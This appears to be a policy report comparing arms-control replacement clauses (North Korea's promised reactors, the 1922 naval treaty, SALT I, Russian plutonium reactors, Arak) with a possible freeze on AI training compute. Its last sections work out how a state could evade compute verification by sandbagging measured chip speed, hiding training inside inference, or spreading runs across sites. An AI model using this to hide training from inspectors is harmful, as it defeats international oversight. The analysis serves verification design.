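In *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors*, Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard (2004) argued that the physical barriers were much lower than the deal's defenders believed. Gilinsky was a former US nuclear regulator, and Hubbard had worked on nuclear weapons at the Livermore laboratory.

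They pointed out that the fuel does not have to stay in for the full four and a half years. When a new reactor stops for its first refuelling, all its fuel has been in use for only one cycle. By their estimate, the core of one reactor would then contain about 330 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than 60 bombs, and 84 per cent of it would be plutonium-239. Hubbard calculated that a simple bomb made from this material with the technology of the first nuclear test in 1945 would have an average yield of 5 kilotons, compared with 13 for weapon-grade plutonium. With technology twice as good, the averages were 10 and 15 kilotons.

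They also thought that North Korea could hide a small separation plant. In 1977 engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had sketched one about 40 metres long. They thought a country could build it in four to six months and get its first 10 kilograms of plutonium about a week after starting it. A team at Sandia National Laboratories designed another in 1996, with an estimated lead time of eight months and a staff of six technicians.

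Nobody is known to have built either plant, and Gilinsky and colleagues concede that the designs leave out important matters such as control instruments. Congress's auditor reviewed the Oak Ridge design in 1978 and questioned how quickly a country could build the plant and how well the country could hide it, but found the idea credible for an experienced team. North Korea had experienced people, but they had worked only with the easier fuel.

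The two sides differ little on the physics. May and colleagues estimate that a first core would contain about 300 kilograms of plutonium, close to Gilinsky's figure. The two sides disagree about whether North Korea could have had a separation plant ready without anyone noticing, and about how fast other governments would have acted.

Gilinsky and colleagues raise another danger, which the plutonium comparison leaves out. Fresh reactor fuel contains no plutonium, but its uranium is enriched to about 4 per cent, and most of the work of enriching uranium to bomb level comes before that point. They calculate that a state would need about 4,000 centrifuges of a type used in Pakistan to make four bombs' worth of uranium a year from natural uranium. It would need only about 700 if it started with reactor fuel and left more of the uranium-235 in the waste.

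In 2001, May and colleagues treated fresh fuel as a minimal risk unless North Korea could enrich uranium, and they knew of no enrichment plant there. The later discovery of North Korea's centrifuge programme weakened that reassurance. The IAEA's usual schedule would have required inspectors to verify the fresh fuel only once a year.

### What inspectors would have noticed

May and colleagues examined four ways North Korea might have misused the reactors and measured each against the IAEA's standard goal of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium within three months.

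North Korea could have tried to steal used fuel from the cooling pond. To move whole assemblies, it would have needed shielded casks large enough to show up in satellite images, and it would have had to replace the missing assemblies with dummies that gave off similar radiation. Single fuel tubes are easier to move, but each contains only 7 to 21 grams of plutonium, so a bomb would take several hundred or more. May and colleagues thought a few stolen tubes would be more useful for testing a hidden separation plant.

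More subtly, North Korea could have used the reactor to make better plutonium in secret. Operators could have slipped special uranium rods into empty channels in the core, or pretended that some fuel had failed in order to remove it early. The rods could have yielded up to 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, about enough for one bomb and slightly more than the old small reactor made. But North Korea would have had to smuggle the rods in, deceive the inspectors who checked the fuel, and then get the material out of the monitored pond.

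Operators could have obtained far more by shutting a reactor down early. Replacing the whole core after about nine months would have yielded about 150 kilograms of roughly weapon-grade plutonium every ten months. They could not have hidden this for long. A running reactor releases about two-thirds of its heat into its surroundings, so satellites can detect when it shuts down, and even an experienced crew needs two to four days to cool it and reach the fuel. North Korea would also have needed to import replacement fuel months ahead of schedule.

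The most ambitious option was to redesign the core around plutonium production. This would have required different fuel, probably more highly enriched, and inspectors could not have missed the work. May and colleagues estimate that other governments would have had at least 15 days' notice before the reactor restarted, and several more weeks before it had made much plutonium.

They found no credible way for North Korea to secretly take a significant amount of plutonium, provided that the equipment worked and inspectors could promptly investigate anything odd. That is a lot to assume, because North Korea had refused to let the IAEA put instruments in its waste tanks.

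The inspection schedule also left little time to detect a diversion. Inspectors would normally have visited every three months, but an IAEA advisory group estimated that turning plutonium in used fuel into a weapon takes one to three months. With a separation plant ready, North Korea might have removed fuel just after one visit and finished a bomb before the next. Faster reporting would have helped, and the IAEA was already testing it at three South Korean reactors, where cameras and seals sent data to Vienna every three minutes.

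Cameras could not have stopped North Korea from openly leaving the treaty. May and colleagues calculated that the most tempting moment to leave would have been the second reactor's first refuelling. North Korea would then have had about 400 kilograms of relatively good plutonium, with 300 in the second reactor's core and 100 in fuel already removed from the first. Other countries would have known roughly how much there was, but they would have needed to respond within weeks or months. Gilinsky and colleagues doubted that they would, because there had been no forceful response when North Korea was believed to have reprocessed its 8,000 stored fuel rods after 2002.

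May and colleagues therefore recommended agreeing in advance to remove the earliest used fuel from North Korea as soon as practical. That would have reduced what the country could seize, but fuel still in a reactor or too hot to move would have remained there.

### The reactor North Korea built for itself

North Korea eventually built its own light-water reactor at Yongbyon. It has a thermal power of 100 megawatts, compared with about 2,800 for each of the promised reactors, and no inspectors monitor it. 38 North's *North Korea’s Pursuit of an ELWR* (2024) describes satellite images that showed heat at the reactor's electrical switchyard and a continuous flow of warm water from its suspected cooling lines, both signs that it was running. The IAEA and other analysts think it started in October 2023.

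Park and Glaser (2024), in *Estimating Potential Tritium and Plutonium Production*, modelled what this reactor could make if North Korea ran it in different ways. If it ran for electricity, it would make 11.8 to 13.6 kilograms a year of plutonium poorly suited to weapons. If operators replaced all the fuel after 200 days, it would make about 15.5 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. Because these quantities are close, how long the fuel stays in the reactor is a much better indicator of whether it is serving a weapons programme than how much plutonium it makes.

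Fifteen kilograms would be two and a half times the old reactor's maximum of about 6. But North Korea would first have to separate plutonium from ceramic fuel, which Park and Glaser consider harder than the reprocessing it has done so far. It would also need more than twice as much enrichment work to keep the reactor supplied.

Gustavsson, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Plutonium Production in the Experimental Light Water Reactor of North Korea*, estimate that the reactor could produce at most 20 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, using fuel enriched to 1.75 per cent or less. The Open Nuclear Network, where one of the co-authors works, explains that this would require very rapid refuelling. The reactor's observed shutdowns last several weeks, which suggests a limit of about 15 kilograms. Outsiders can therefore use the shutdowns to narrow the estimate, but they still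 do not know the reactor's true power, fuel design or refuelling method.

North Korea controls the design and fuel of this reactor, but it would not have controlled those of the promised ones. The difference matters because light-water reactors can make weapon-grade plutonium efficiently if the core is designed for it, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2012), where Albright and Higgins had written their reply to Congress.

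With lithium in its core, the reactor could also make tritium, a form of hydrogen that lets a bomb get a similar yield from less plutonium. Park and Glaser calculate that it could make 48 to 82 grams a year. That amount could supply two to four new warheads a year. The dispute between the House committee and Albright and Higgins concerned only plutonium, so even a careful version of their comparison would have left out tritium.

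### Usable output in the time available

A better test than total plutonium is how much of it North Korea could have turned into weapons before others could respond, compared with the amount under a stated baseline. The published figures are enough for a rough calculation with a 90-day response time.

The baseline for this comparison is North Korea's plants as they stood in 1994. At 60 to 70 kilograms of plutonium a year, the reprocessing plant could have extracted about 16 kilograms from the stored fuel in 90 days, enough for three bombs. If North Korea had instead given up that fuel, received one light-water reactor and broken the agreement at the first refuelling, it would have had no bombs from the new fuel after 90 days unless it had a plant able to handle it. A hidden plant that performed as the Oak Ridge engineers hoped could have extracted about 200 kilograms in that time, enough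 for 40 bombs.

If the response took as long as a year, North Korea could in principle have built the Oak Ridge plant after breaking the agreement and still had time to process the entire core.

On these figures, the promised reactors would not have undone the freeze as long as North Korea had no suitable separation plant and other governments acted within a few months. If either condition failed, the reactors could have left North Korea with a much faster route to a large arsenal than the one it gave up. The House committee was therefore right that the reactors carried a serious risk, but its figure of 65 bombs a year was a poor measure of that risk.

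None of these works applies the test to computing, but it seems to carry over. It would measure how much training new chips could do before anyone could intervene, compared with a stated baseline. Chips that can both train and run models could be used for training without any step as slow as separating plutonium.

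## Other treaties that allowed replacement under a limit

Governments had been writing replacement clauses into arms agreements for more than seventy years before the deal with North Korea. Warships age and missiles improve, so a limit meant to last usually needs a rule about what may replace old equipment. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave each navy a timetable for new battleships. Under a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, a country had to give up an old missile launcher for each extra one it put on a submarine. Russia kept three plutonium reactors running until ordinary power plants could replace them, and Iran agreed to rebuild a reactor so that it would make less plutonium.

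### A timetable for battleships

The Washington treaty bound the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy, and mainly limited capital ships. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) defines a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches. In practice that meant battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each replace their capital ships up to a total of 525,000 tons, Japan up to 315,000, and France and Italy up to 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns of more than 16 inches. These totals equal exactly 15 ships of the largest size each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy.

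The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required cuts before it allowed most replacements. The United States had to dispose of 28 ships, 13 of them unfinished. No navy could then start a new capital ship until November 1931, apart from two British ships and some French and Italian tonnage. After that, a navy could replace a ship 20 years after its completion, and could lay the new ship's keel up to three years earlier. Tables in the treaty set out what each navy would start, finish and scrap each year. In 1934, for instance, the United States would finish two battleships and scrap the *Florida*, the *Utah* and the *Wyoming*.

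The negotiators cared about each country's final total and did not require an equal exchange of old ships for new. Britain could build its two new battleships immediately, but had to scrap four old ones when the new ones were ready, giving up 91,500 tons for 70,000. The United States could finish two battleships that together displaced about 65,000 tons and had to give up only 40,000.

The naval treaty also covered late delivery. Otherwise, a navy could have kept an old ship longer by building its replacement slowly. The navy had to start disabling the old ship when the new one was complete or, if the new one was late, within four years of laying its keel. It then had six months to remove the guns, ammunition, range-finders and much else. The Agreed Framework had no such deadline, so North Korea could keep its frozen plants for as long as the reactors were late.

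A navy could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to an existing ship, but with a few exceptions it could not change the side armour or the main guns.

The treaty had no inspections and relied on governments to report to one another. Each had to give the names of the ships it was replacing, the dates when it authorised, started and finished the new ones, and their size. This arrangement was probably enough to reveal an extra battleship, because building one would have occupied a shipyard for years. Weight would have been harder to check, because the treaty measured a ship complete and ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water, and an observer on the quay could not easily work that out.

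The clause with the largest consequences was meant to save money. It let each navy convert two hulls that it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, although the limit for any other carrier was 27,000 tons. These conversions counted towards a separate carrier total of 135,000 tons for the United States and 81,000 for Japan. The Americans converted the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, and the Japanese converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, all of which were on the treaty's scrapping lists. The *Akagi* and the *Kaga* took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

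The treaty allowed the conversions. In 1922 it still classed existing carriers as experimental, so the negotiators had put their tightest limits on the ships that seemed decisive and let some of the hulls be converted into a type of ship whose importance they could not yet judge. They were more cautious about merchant ships. In peacetime, the only preparation they allowed for converting one into a warship was strengthening its decks for guns of up to 6 inches.

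The three largest navies hardly used the timetable. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930 (text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*), the powers agreed not to lay down replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended two years later. The United States and Japan therefore built no replacement capital ships while the Washington treaty was in force, and Britain built only the two it was permitted.

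A promised replacement date therefore did not force anyone to build on that date. The parties could agree to postpone construction while they still wanted the limit. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō Tomosaburō, who headed the Japanese delegation, had accepted limits on Japan's fleet because the Americans would have to shrink theirs in return. By 1934 Japan's government no longer wanted that bargain, and better reporting of keels and tonnages would not have changed that.

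### One new launcher for one old one

The 1972 agreement, usually called the Interim Agreement, came out of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) and was due to last five years. The commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) describes it as a "holding action" to slow the competition while the two governments negotiated a more complete agreement.

The SALT I Interim Agreement counted launchers, meaning silos on land and missile tubes in submarines, and did not limit the number of missiles or warheads. Neither side could start building fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The United States had 1,054 of these and the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618. Unfinished launchers counted toward the Soviet total from the first day, and the Soviet Union could complete them.

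The rule for submarines was more flexible. Under the protocol in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), the United States could increase its submarine launchers from 656 to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950. For every launcher above the lower figure, the country had to retire an old one, either a land-based launcher of a type deployed before 1964 or a launcher on an older submarine. It had to start dismantling the old launchers when the new submarine began its sea trials.

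The two governments later worked out the details in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that met in private to settle questions about carrying out the agreement. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* (1976) quotes the resulting procedures. The owner had four months from the start of sea trials to finish dismantling. The dismantling had to ensure that bringing a launcher back into use would not be much quicker than building a new one, and that the other side could detect, from outside, any attempt to do so. After wrecking a silo, the owner had to leave the hole open for six months before filling it with earth.

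The holes had to stay open because neither side had inspectors in the other's country. Each watched the other with national technical means, chiefly satellites. Both promised not to interfere with the other's observation or deliberately hide things from it.

Under this arrangement, the United States did detect that the Soviet Union had fallen behind. The Soviets should have finished dismantling 51 launchers by about 1 March 1976, but the CIA found that they had finished eight. According to a 1979 compliance report in the record of a U.S. Senate hearing, the Americans had decided to raise the matter, but before they did, the Soviets admitted that 41 launchers were late. The Soviets also promised to catch up by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until they had. On 1 June they announced that they had finished dismantling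 all 51.

That was a sensible remedy because it held back the new capacity until the old capacity was gone. But the Soviets' catching up was less complete than the Senate record suggests. Five more submarines, with a total of 72 launchers, began trials or were about to begin them that year, which raised the number of old launchers the Soviets should have dismantled or started dismantling from 51 to 123. In October 1976 the CIA reported that 67 should have been fully dismantled. It counted at least 39 that were, and another 20 where the work was essentially complete but equipment remained at the site. The Soviets therefore probably overstated their progress in their June announcement. However, the later compliance report found that none of the retired launchers could fire a missile or return to service quickly, which is what mattered militarily.

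Some other disputes were about ordinary building work. From 1973, American crews put prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet over missile silos while they modernised them. The shelters stayed in place for between ten days and four weeks. They kept the weather off, but they also stopped Soviet satellites from seeing the work. After Soviet complaints, the United States decided in 1977 to cut the shelters' size by almost half, and in May 1979 it stopped using them. The Soviets removed a large net they had stretched over a test silo. The two sides did not agree in either case that there had been a violation.

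The Soviets also asked about 177 American launchers for obsolete Atlas and Titan missiles, which the United States had taken out of service by the end of 1966. The United States replied that the agreement did not cover launchers retired before it began, but gave some information to show that they would be hard to reactivate. Old capacity left out of the baseline can worry the other side as much as the capacity it includes.

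The replacement rule worked, judging by the launcher totals. In June 1979 the Soviet Union declared 1,398 land-based launchers and 950 on submarines (reproduced in Federation of American Scientists, 1979), for a total of 2,348, compared with 2,358 in 1972. It had added 210 submarine launchers and given up about as many on land. The agreement had formally expired in October 1977, but both governments had said they would keep observing it.

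The agreement expressly permitted both sides to modernise the missiles in their launchers, with two restrictions. Neither side could enlarge a silo by more than 10 to 15 per cent, or convert a launcher for a light missile into one for a modern heavy missile. But they never agreed on what "heavy" meant. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one as heavy. The Soviets had made clear that they did not accept this definition, and they later deployed the SS-19. The United States complained about the missile's size in 1975, but itself concluded that the SS-19 did not break the agreement. Sidney Graybeal, who had been the first American commissioner on the joint body, told senators that "silence does not mean agreement" when he warned them about relying on one-sided declarations.

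Critics took this as proof of bad faith. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* said the Soviets did not accept, except when it suited them, that arms agreements have a spirit that binds both sides. Even if that is true, it is mostly a reason to agree on definitions before signing. The two sides did define heavy missiles by weight in the SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force.

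The larger gap concerned warheads. Engineers had learned to put several on one missile and aim each at a different target (MIRV). By 1979, 608 of the Soviet land-based launchers held missiles of this kind. Edward Rowny, an American negotiator, said in an interview published in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that the three Soviet types carried four, six and ten warheads. Even at four each, 608 launchers would hold more than 2,400 warheads. Rowny opposed SALT II and had reason to stress the Soviet numbers, but the United States had also been putting more warheads on its missiles. According to another page from the Federation of American Scientists, it had added no missile launchers since 1967 but was rapidly fitting MIRVs to its missiles. Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions* puts the two countries' combined growth at 12,000 warheads over the following decade.

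So the number of launchers barely changed while the force they carried grew several times over. A limit on the electric power of data centres has the same weakness. The Interim Agreement's defenders could fairly answer that it was a stopgap, and that without it there might have been more launchers as well as more warheads. But the commentary mentions no rule on warheads for the remaining launchers, and the one-for-one rule gave the owner a strong reason to put its best missiles in the new tubes.

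### Power plants in place of plutonium reactors

In the 1990s Russia had three reactors that made plutonium for weapons and also heated two towns. Two were at Seversk and one at Zheleznogorsk, both in Siberia. In June 1994 Russia agreed with the United States to shut them by 2000. An annex to the agreement (copy held by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, 1994) lists 13 Russian plutonium reactors, and the other ten had already closed or soon would.

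The Russian government then refused to let the agreement enter into force until the towns had another source of energy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Sign Agreements On Plutonium-Production Reactors* reports that the three reactors supplied most of the local heat and electricity. Russia's concern seems genuine, since shutting them down without a replacement would have left the towns without most of their heating in the Siberian winter. It also strengthened Russia's bargaining position, because the Americans wanted plutonium production to end and the Russians could truthfully say that they could not stop yet.

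After a 1995 study, the two governments decided to keep the reactors but change their cores. The September 1997 agreement (text in NTI 1997) required this conversion to end the production of plutonium better than ordinary reactor grade by 31 December 2000. The Jamestown Foundation estimated the cost at $150 million, of which the United States would pay up to $80 million.

The conversion did not happen. In March 2003 the two governments decided instead to close the reactors and, with American help, replace them with new or refurbished fossil-fuel power stations (USINFO 2003). The reactors would keep running until the replacements were ready, which the Acronym Institute gave as 2008 at Seversk and 2011 at Zheleznogorsk. Work could not begin immediately because American officials had no right to enter the closed cities. A further agreement in July gave them access (U.S. Department of Energy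 2003). The Seversk reactors shut down in April and June 2008 and the Zheleznogorsk reactor in April 2010.

NNSA's *Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement* describes two parts to verification. Monitors checked that closed plutonium reactors in both countries stayed closed, and the plutonium that the three Russian reactors went on making had to go into secure storage, where officials could account for it. NNSA, the American agency responsible, estimated that this plutonium would total at least nine tonnes once Russia had separated it all. That is enough for 1,800 bombs at 5 kilograms each, the figure that Albright and Higgins used for weapon-grade plutonium.

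The delay was therefore a serious problem, at least on paper. But Russia already had thousands of warheads, so the additional plutonium mattered less than it would have in North Korea, and monitored storage kept it out of weapons as long as Russia complied. A country with no arsenal should not be allowed as long a delay.

The switch to fossil fuel is the easiest solution to verify in any of these agreements. A converted reactor would still have produced plutonium of a lower grade, and inspectors would have had to keep checking its fuel and how long the fuel stayed in. A coal-fired boiler cannot make plutonium, so once the replacement was running and the reactor was shut, inspectors only had to verify that the reactor stayed shut. The switch was possible because the towns needed heat, which does not have to come from a reactor.

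It also reversed the order the United States used with North Korea, because Russia got its replacements first. That protected the towns from a broken promise, but the Americans had to accept continued production whenever construction was late.

### Redesigning the reactor at Arak

Iran's reactor near Arak, also called Khondab, was unfinished when Iran and six powers made their nuclear agreement in 2015. Its original design used heavy water, which contains a heavier isotope of hydrogen, so it could run on unenriched uranium. It was planned to produce 40 megawatts of heat, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Iraqi agency Shafaq News (2026) reports that it would have made around 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb.

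The agreement let Iran replace the reactor with a different one on the same site. The European External Action Service's *Annex I* required a design that minimised plutonium production and made no weapon-grade plutonium in normal operation. Power could not exceed 20 megawatts, and the fuel would be uranium enriched to at most 3.67 per cent, with about 350 kilograms of uranium oxide in a full core. Iran would own the reactor and manage the project, with help from a working group of the other parties.

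Several checks applied before the reactor could start:

- Iran had to take out the existing calandria, the vessel that holds the fuel channels, and fill its openings with concrete so that the IAEA could confirm nobody could use it again.
- A joint commission of the parties would review the final design, normally within three months.
- The IAEA would monitor construction and report whether it matched that design.
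- An international partnership would make the first load of fuel outside Iran.

The agreement also restricted how Iran could operate the reactor. For the reactor's whole life, Iran had to send its used fuel abroad within a year of unloading it, or as soon as the receiving country thought it safe to move. Iran also agreed not to reprocess used fuel for 15 years. If it had decided to misuse the reactor, it would therefore have had little material on hand and no declared plant to treat it. Misuse would still have been possible, because much of the old site would have remained under the agreement's requirement to reuse as much existing infrastructure as possible, and a government that broke with the deal could have changed the fuel or stopped the exports.

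Iran disabled the reactor early, and NTI's *Arak Nuclear Complex* records that the IAEA confirmed the core's removal in January 2016. Rebuilding was much slower. An Iranian spokesman had expected the main design to take a year and its approval another three months, according to The Express Tribune. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Britain took its place in the working group. Shafaq News says that the group then failed to do its part and Iran carried on alone. The *Wall Street Journal*, as cited in Kurdistan24's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Says Iranian Heavy Water Plant Damaged After Israeli Strike*, reported instead that Iran had not converted the reactor as the agreement required. The reactor was still unfinished in 2025, and Iran had told the IAEA that the reactor would start operating in 2026, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Israeli strikes hit Iranian reactor being built, nearby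 plant, IAEA says* (2025).

Monitoring weakened in the meantime. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the agreement. In May 2025 the IAEA reported that it had last checked the neighbouring heavy-water plant in February 2021, and said it could no longer reconstruct how much heavy water Iran had made. But its inspectors had checked the reactor itself on 14 May 2025.

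Israel bombed the reactor five weeks later. Dawn quotes the Israeli military as saying that it aimed at the seal of the core, which it called a key component in plutonium production. Another IAEA report from 2025 confirms that there was no nuclear material inside. The recent inspection had not protected the site, but the strike was part of a much wider attack on Iran's nuclear programme, so it is weak evidence of how convincing Israel found the redesign itself. In September 2025 the old UN resolutions on Iran came back into force. As the IAEA board's resolution of November 2025 recalled, they oblige Iran to suspend all work on heavy-water projects, including the reactor that the 2015 agreement had promised to help build.

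Israel struck the site again on 27 March 2026. The IAEA found severe damage to the heavy-water plant, according to Al Arabiya's *Iran's heavy water production plant no longer operational, IAEA says* (2026). Its statement covered only the plant, though some later accounts apply it to the reactor. *Iran war* (Shelton, Hubenko and colleagues, 2026) does report an Iranian official saying that the strikes had hit the research reactor. Inspectors have not been able to check the damage. By mid-November 2026, Iran had not let them return to any of the facilities bombed in June 2025, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

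Iran had no working reactor at Arak for more than nine years, from the removal of the core until the first strike. North Korea restarted its frozen plants within weeks of deciding to. This suggests that disabling a plant is more effective than sealing it, although Iran had been building the Arak reactor since 2004 without finishing it and might have been slow anyway. The redesign remains untested because nobody ever ran the new reactor.

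### The four agreements compared

| Agreement | Counting rule | Replacement rule | Verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Tons of capital ship, with a size limit for each ship | By age, after a ten-year pause; each navy could convert two hulls into carriers | Notices between governments | The largest navies extended the pause until the treaty ended in 1936; converted carriers fought in the next war |
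| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers, including those under construction | One old launcher out for each extra submarine launcher; better missiles allowed | Satellites and a joint commission | Soviet launcher total stayed level; warheads multiplied |
| Plutonium reactor agreement, 1997 | Weapon-grade plutonium production at three reactors | New cores at first, then fossil-fuel plants | Monitoring of closed reactors and stored plutonium | Production ended in 2010, almost ten years late |
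| Arak, under the Iran agreement, 2015 | Reactor power, fuel and design | A redesigned reactor on the same site; used fuel sent abroad | IAEA checks on the old core, construction and operation | Old core disabled; new reactor never ran; Israel bombed the site |

Four agreements, chosen for their different rules, cannot show how often replacement clauses fail or which kind is best. Negotiators chose each rule to suit the equipment and parties involved, so the rules alone do not explain the results. Japan's change of policy ended the naval limits, and the American withdrawal and then a war disrupted the plan for Arak. A different replacement clause might not have changed either outcome.

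None of the four cases involved inspectors monitoring how an owner used a working replacement that had both permitted and forbidden uses. The Soviet submarines and the converted carriers were openly weapons, the Russian power stations could not make plutonium, and the reactor at Arak never started. A data centre that can both train and run models would be a replacement with both kinds of use.

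## How much training capacity a new data centre adds

How much forbidden work a new data centre could do is a matter of multiplication:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

This is the breakout formula turned round, without the preparation time. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves.

Suppose that a state freezes 100,000 H100-equivalents and a rival promises it an inference campus with 400,000. Both sets of chips would achieve 40 per cent utilisation, and the agreement forbids training runs of 10^27 FLOP or more. These figures are illustrative but realistic in size. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest data centres of that time at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A run of 10^27 FLOP would be about twice the size of the training run for xAI's Grok 4, which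 Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calls the largest to date.

| Chips in use | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | FLOP in 30 days | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen stock (100,000) | 289 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Campus (400,000) | 72 days | 4.1 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| Both (500,000) | 58 days | 5.2 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| A tenth of the campus (40,000) | 723 days | 4.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

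The campus cuts the time from 289 days to 72. Adding the frozen chips saves only another two weeks, so once the campus is open, keeping them frozen makes little difference to a run of this size. The state could also use just a tenth of the campus to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 72 days, while the rest continued analysing X-rays for customers.

### How fast the chips really run

Forty per cent is a reasonable middle figure for utilisation. NVIDIA measured 51 per cent when it trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips at one site, and Epoch AI assumes 30 per cent for a much larger run. The campus would need 96 days to reach 10^27 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation and 57 days at 51 per cent.

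Utilisation can also change after an inspector has measured it. NVIDIA reports that software changes alone made one training program about six times faster, and another nearly ten times faster over six months. Gains that large are possible only when the software starts out badly tuned, because a campus already at 40 per cent utilisation could speed up by a factor of 2.5 at most. But a state that wanted its campus to look slow could run badly tuned software until it needed the speed.

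Peak speed depends on precision, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Low precision used to be mainly for inference, because a finished model tolerates rough numbers better than one in training, but developers have been finding ways to train with it too. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that the company used a 4-bit format to train a model with 550 billion parameters. If the state could train with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the campus would need 36 days instead of 72 on the same hardware. An agreement that counts H100-equivalents therefore has to name the precision, and it should probably name the lowest one at which anybody has trained a large model.

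### When inference hardware can train

All of this assumes that the campus can train models at all. Training a model takes more memory than running it, because the chips have to hold the model's weights, the gradients (corrections calculated from each batch of examples) and a running record of earlier corrections. Common training methods need about 16 bytes for each parameter, compared with 2 bytes for running the model at 16-bit precision. A model with 72 billion parameters would need about 144 gigabytes to run and about 1,150 to train.

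That difference is large for a single chip but small for a data centre. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe training a model of exactly this size on servers with eight B200 chips each. They divided the weights, gradients and records among the eight chips, and moved records off the chips whenever a stage of the work did not need them. A lack of memory would stop someone from training a large model on a handful of inference chips, but a campus with 400,000 H100-equivalents would have plenty.

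Limiting the links between chips is a more promising barrier. A group of chips that answers a question sends out text, at a few bytes per word. Chips that train one model together have to exchange gradients, and a full set of gradients contains one number for each of the model's parameters. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using this difference. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal links and very slow external ones, fast enough for text but too slow for gradients. This barrier disappears if the builder gives the campus a full training network, whether for flexibility or because it is the standard design.

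MIRI would prefer chips that cannot train at all, but negotiators cannot simply order them. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the mechanisms whose development has to start early. The specialised inference chips already on sale could still be used for training, even if much of their speed were wasted. A campus with 400,000 H100-equivalents of these chips, training at only 10 per cent utilisation, would match the frozen stock at 40 per cent.

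### Training that is mostly inference

Some training consists largely of inference, which means running the model. In reinforcement learning, the model runs to generate attempts at many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

The company Prime Intellect did this across more than 800 groups of chips when it trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, the network that generated attempts used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights. The generating chips can be far away and on ordinary connections because, in this kind of training, they can work with a version of the model that is two to five updates old.

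The ratio of the campus's capacity to that of the frozen stock is also four to one. If the state switched its old chips back on to update the weights and had the campus generate attempts, all 500,000 H100-equivalents would be working on one training run. Inspectors at the campus would see only inference. The state could also use hidden chips for the updates. The link restrictions that Scher and Thiergart suggest would do little to prevent this, because the attempts are text, which needs little bandwidth.

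If the counting rule covers only the compute used to update weights, a run of 10^27 FLOP with this ratio would count as 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

INTELLECT-2 is one fairly small run, and its designers deliberately shifted work towards inference by discarding attempts that taught the model nothing. Other methods will have different ratios of inference to training. Whatever the ratio, anyone writing a rule that permits all inference and forbids all training has to decide whether generating attempts during a training run counts as inference or training.

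### Training across distant sites

The promised capacity can be spread across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training (2025)* distinguishes distributed training, in which one owner uses many sites, from decentralised training, in which many owners pool their chips. A state that breaks a freeze would most likely use distributed training, for which the evidence is stronger.

With good links, splitting training between distant sites slows it only slightly. NVIDIA repeated its test of a 340-billion-parameter model with half the chips in Chicago and half about 1,000 kilometres away in Virginia. It got over 96 per cent of the single-site speed, and utilisation fell from 51 to 49 per cent. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that Meta has run training jobs on 100,000 chips across several buildings since it trained Llama 4. Meta's engineers keep work that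 needs constant communication inside one zone of a building, and only 11.3 per cent of the traffic passes between buildings. When the team added as much as 500 kilometres of fibre to a test network, the time chips took to exchange data mostly grew in proportion to the distance.

Epoch AI has modelled a much larger network of 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800-kilometre fibre ring and drawing 10 gigawatts in all. Network delays would add at most 5 per cent to the training time, and the network would add less than 1 per cent to the construction cost. Nobody has built such a network, and it would be hard to build unnoticed. Each link would need about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

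Developers can also use slow links if each site trains its own copy of the model for a while and then shares only the accumulated changes. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, did this at Google with a 12-billion-parameter model and eight groups of chips around the United States. Training ran at about the speed of a single site, while the conventional method over the same links was more than ten times slower. Google DeepMind puts those links at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing internet connections between data centres can roughly provide. In separate comparisons, models of up to 9 billion parameters matched the quality of conventionally trained ones.

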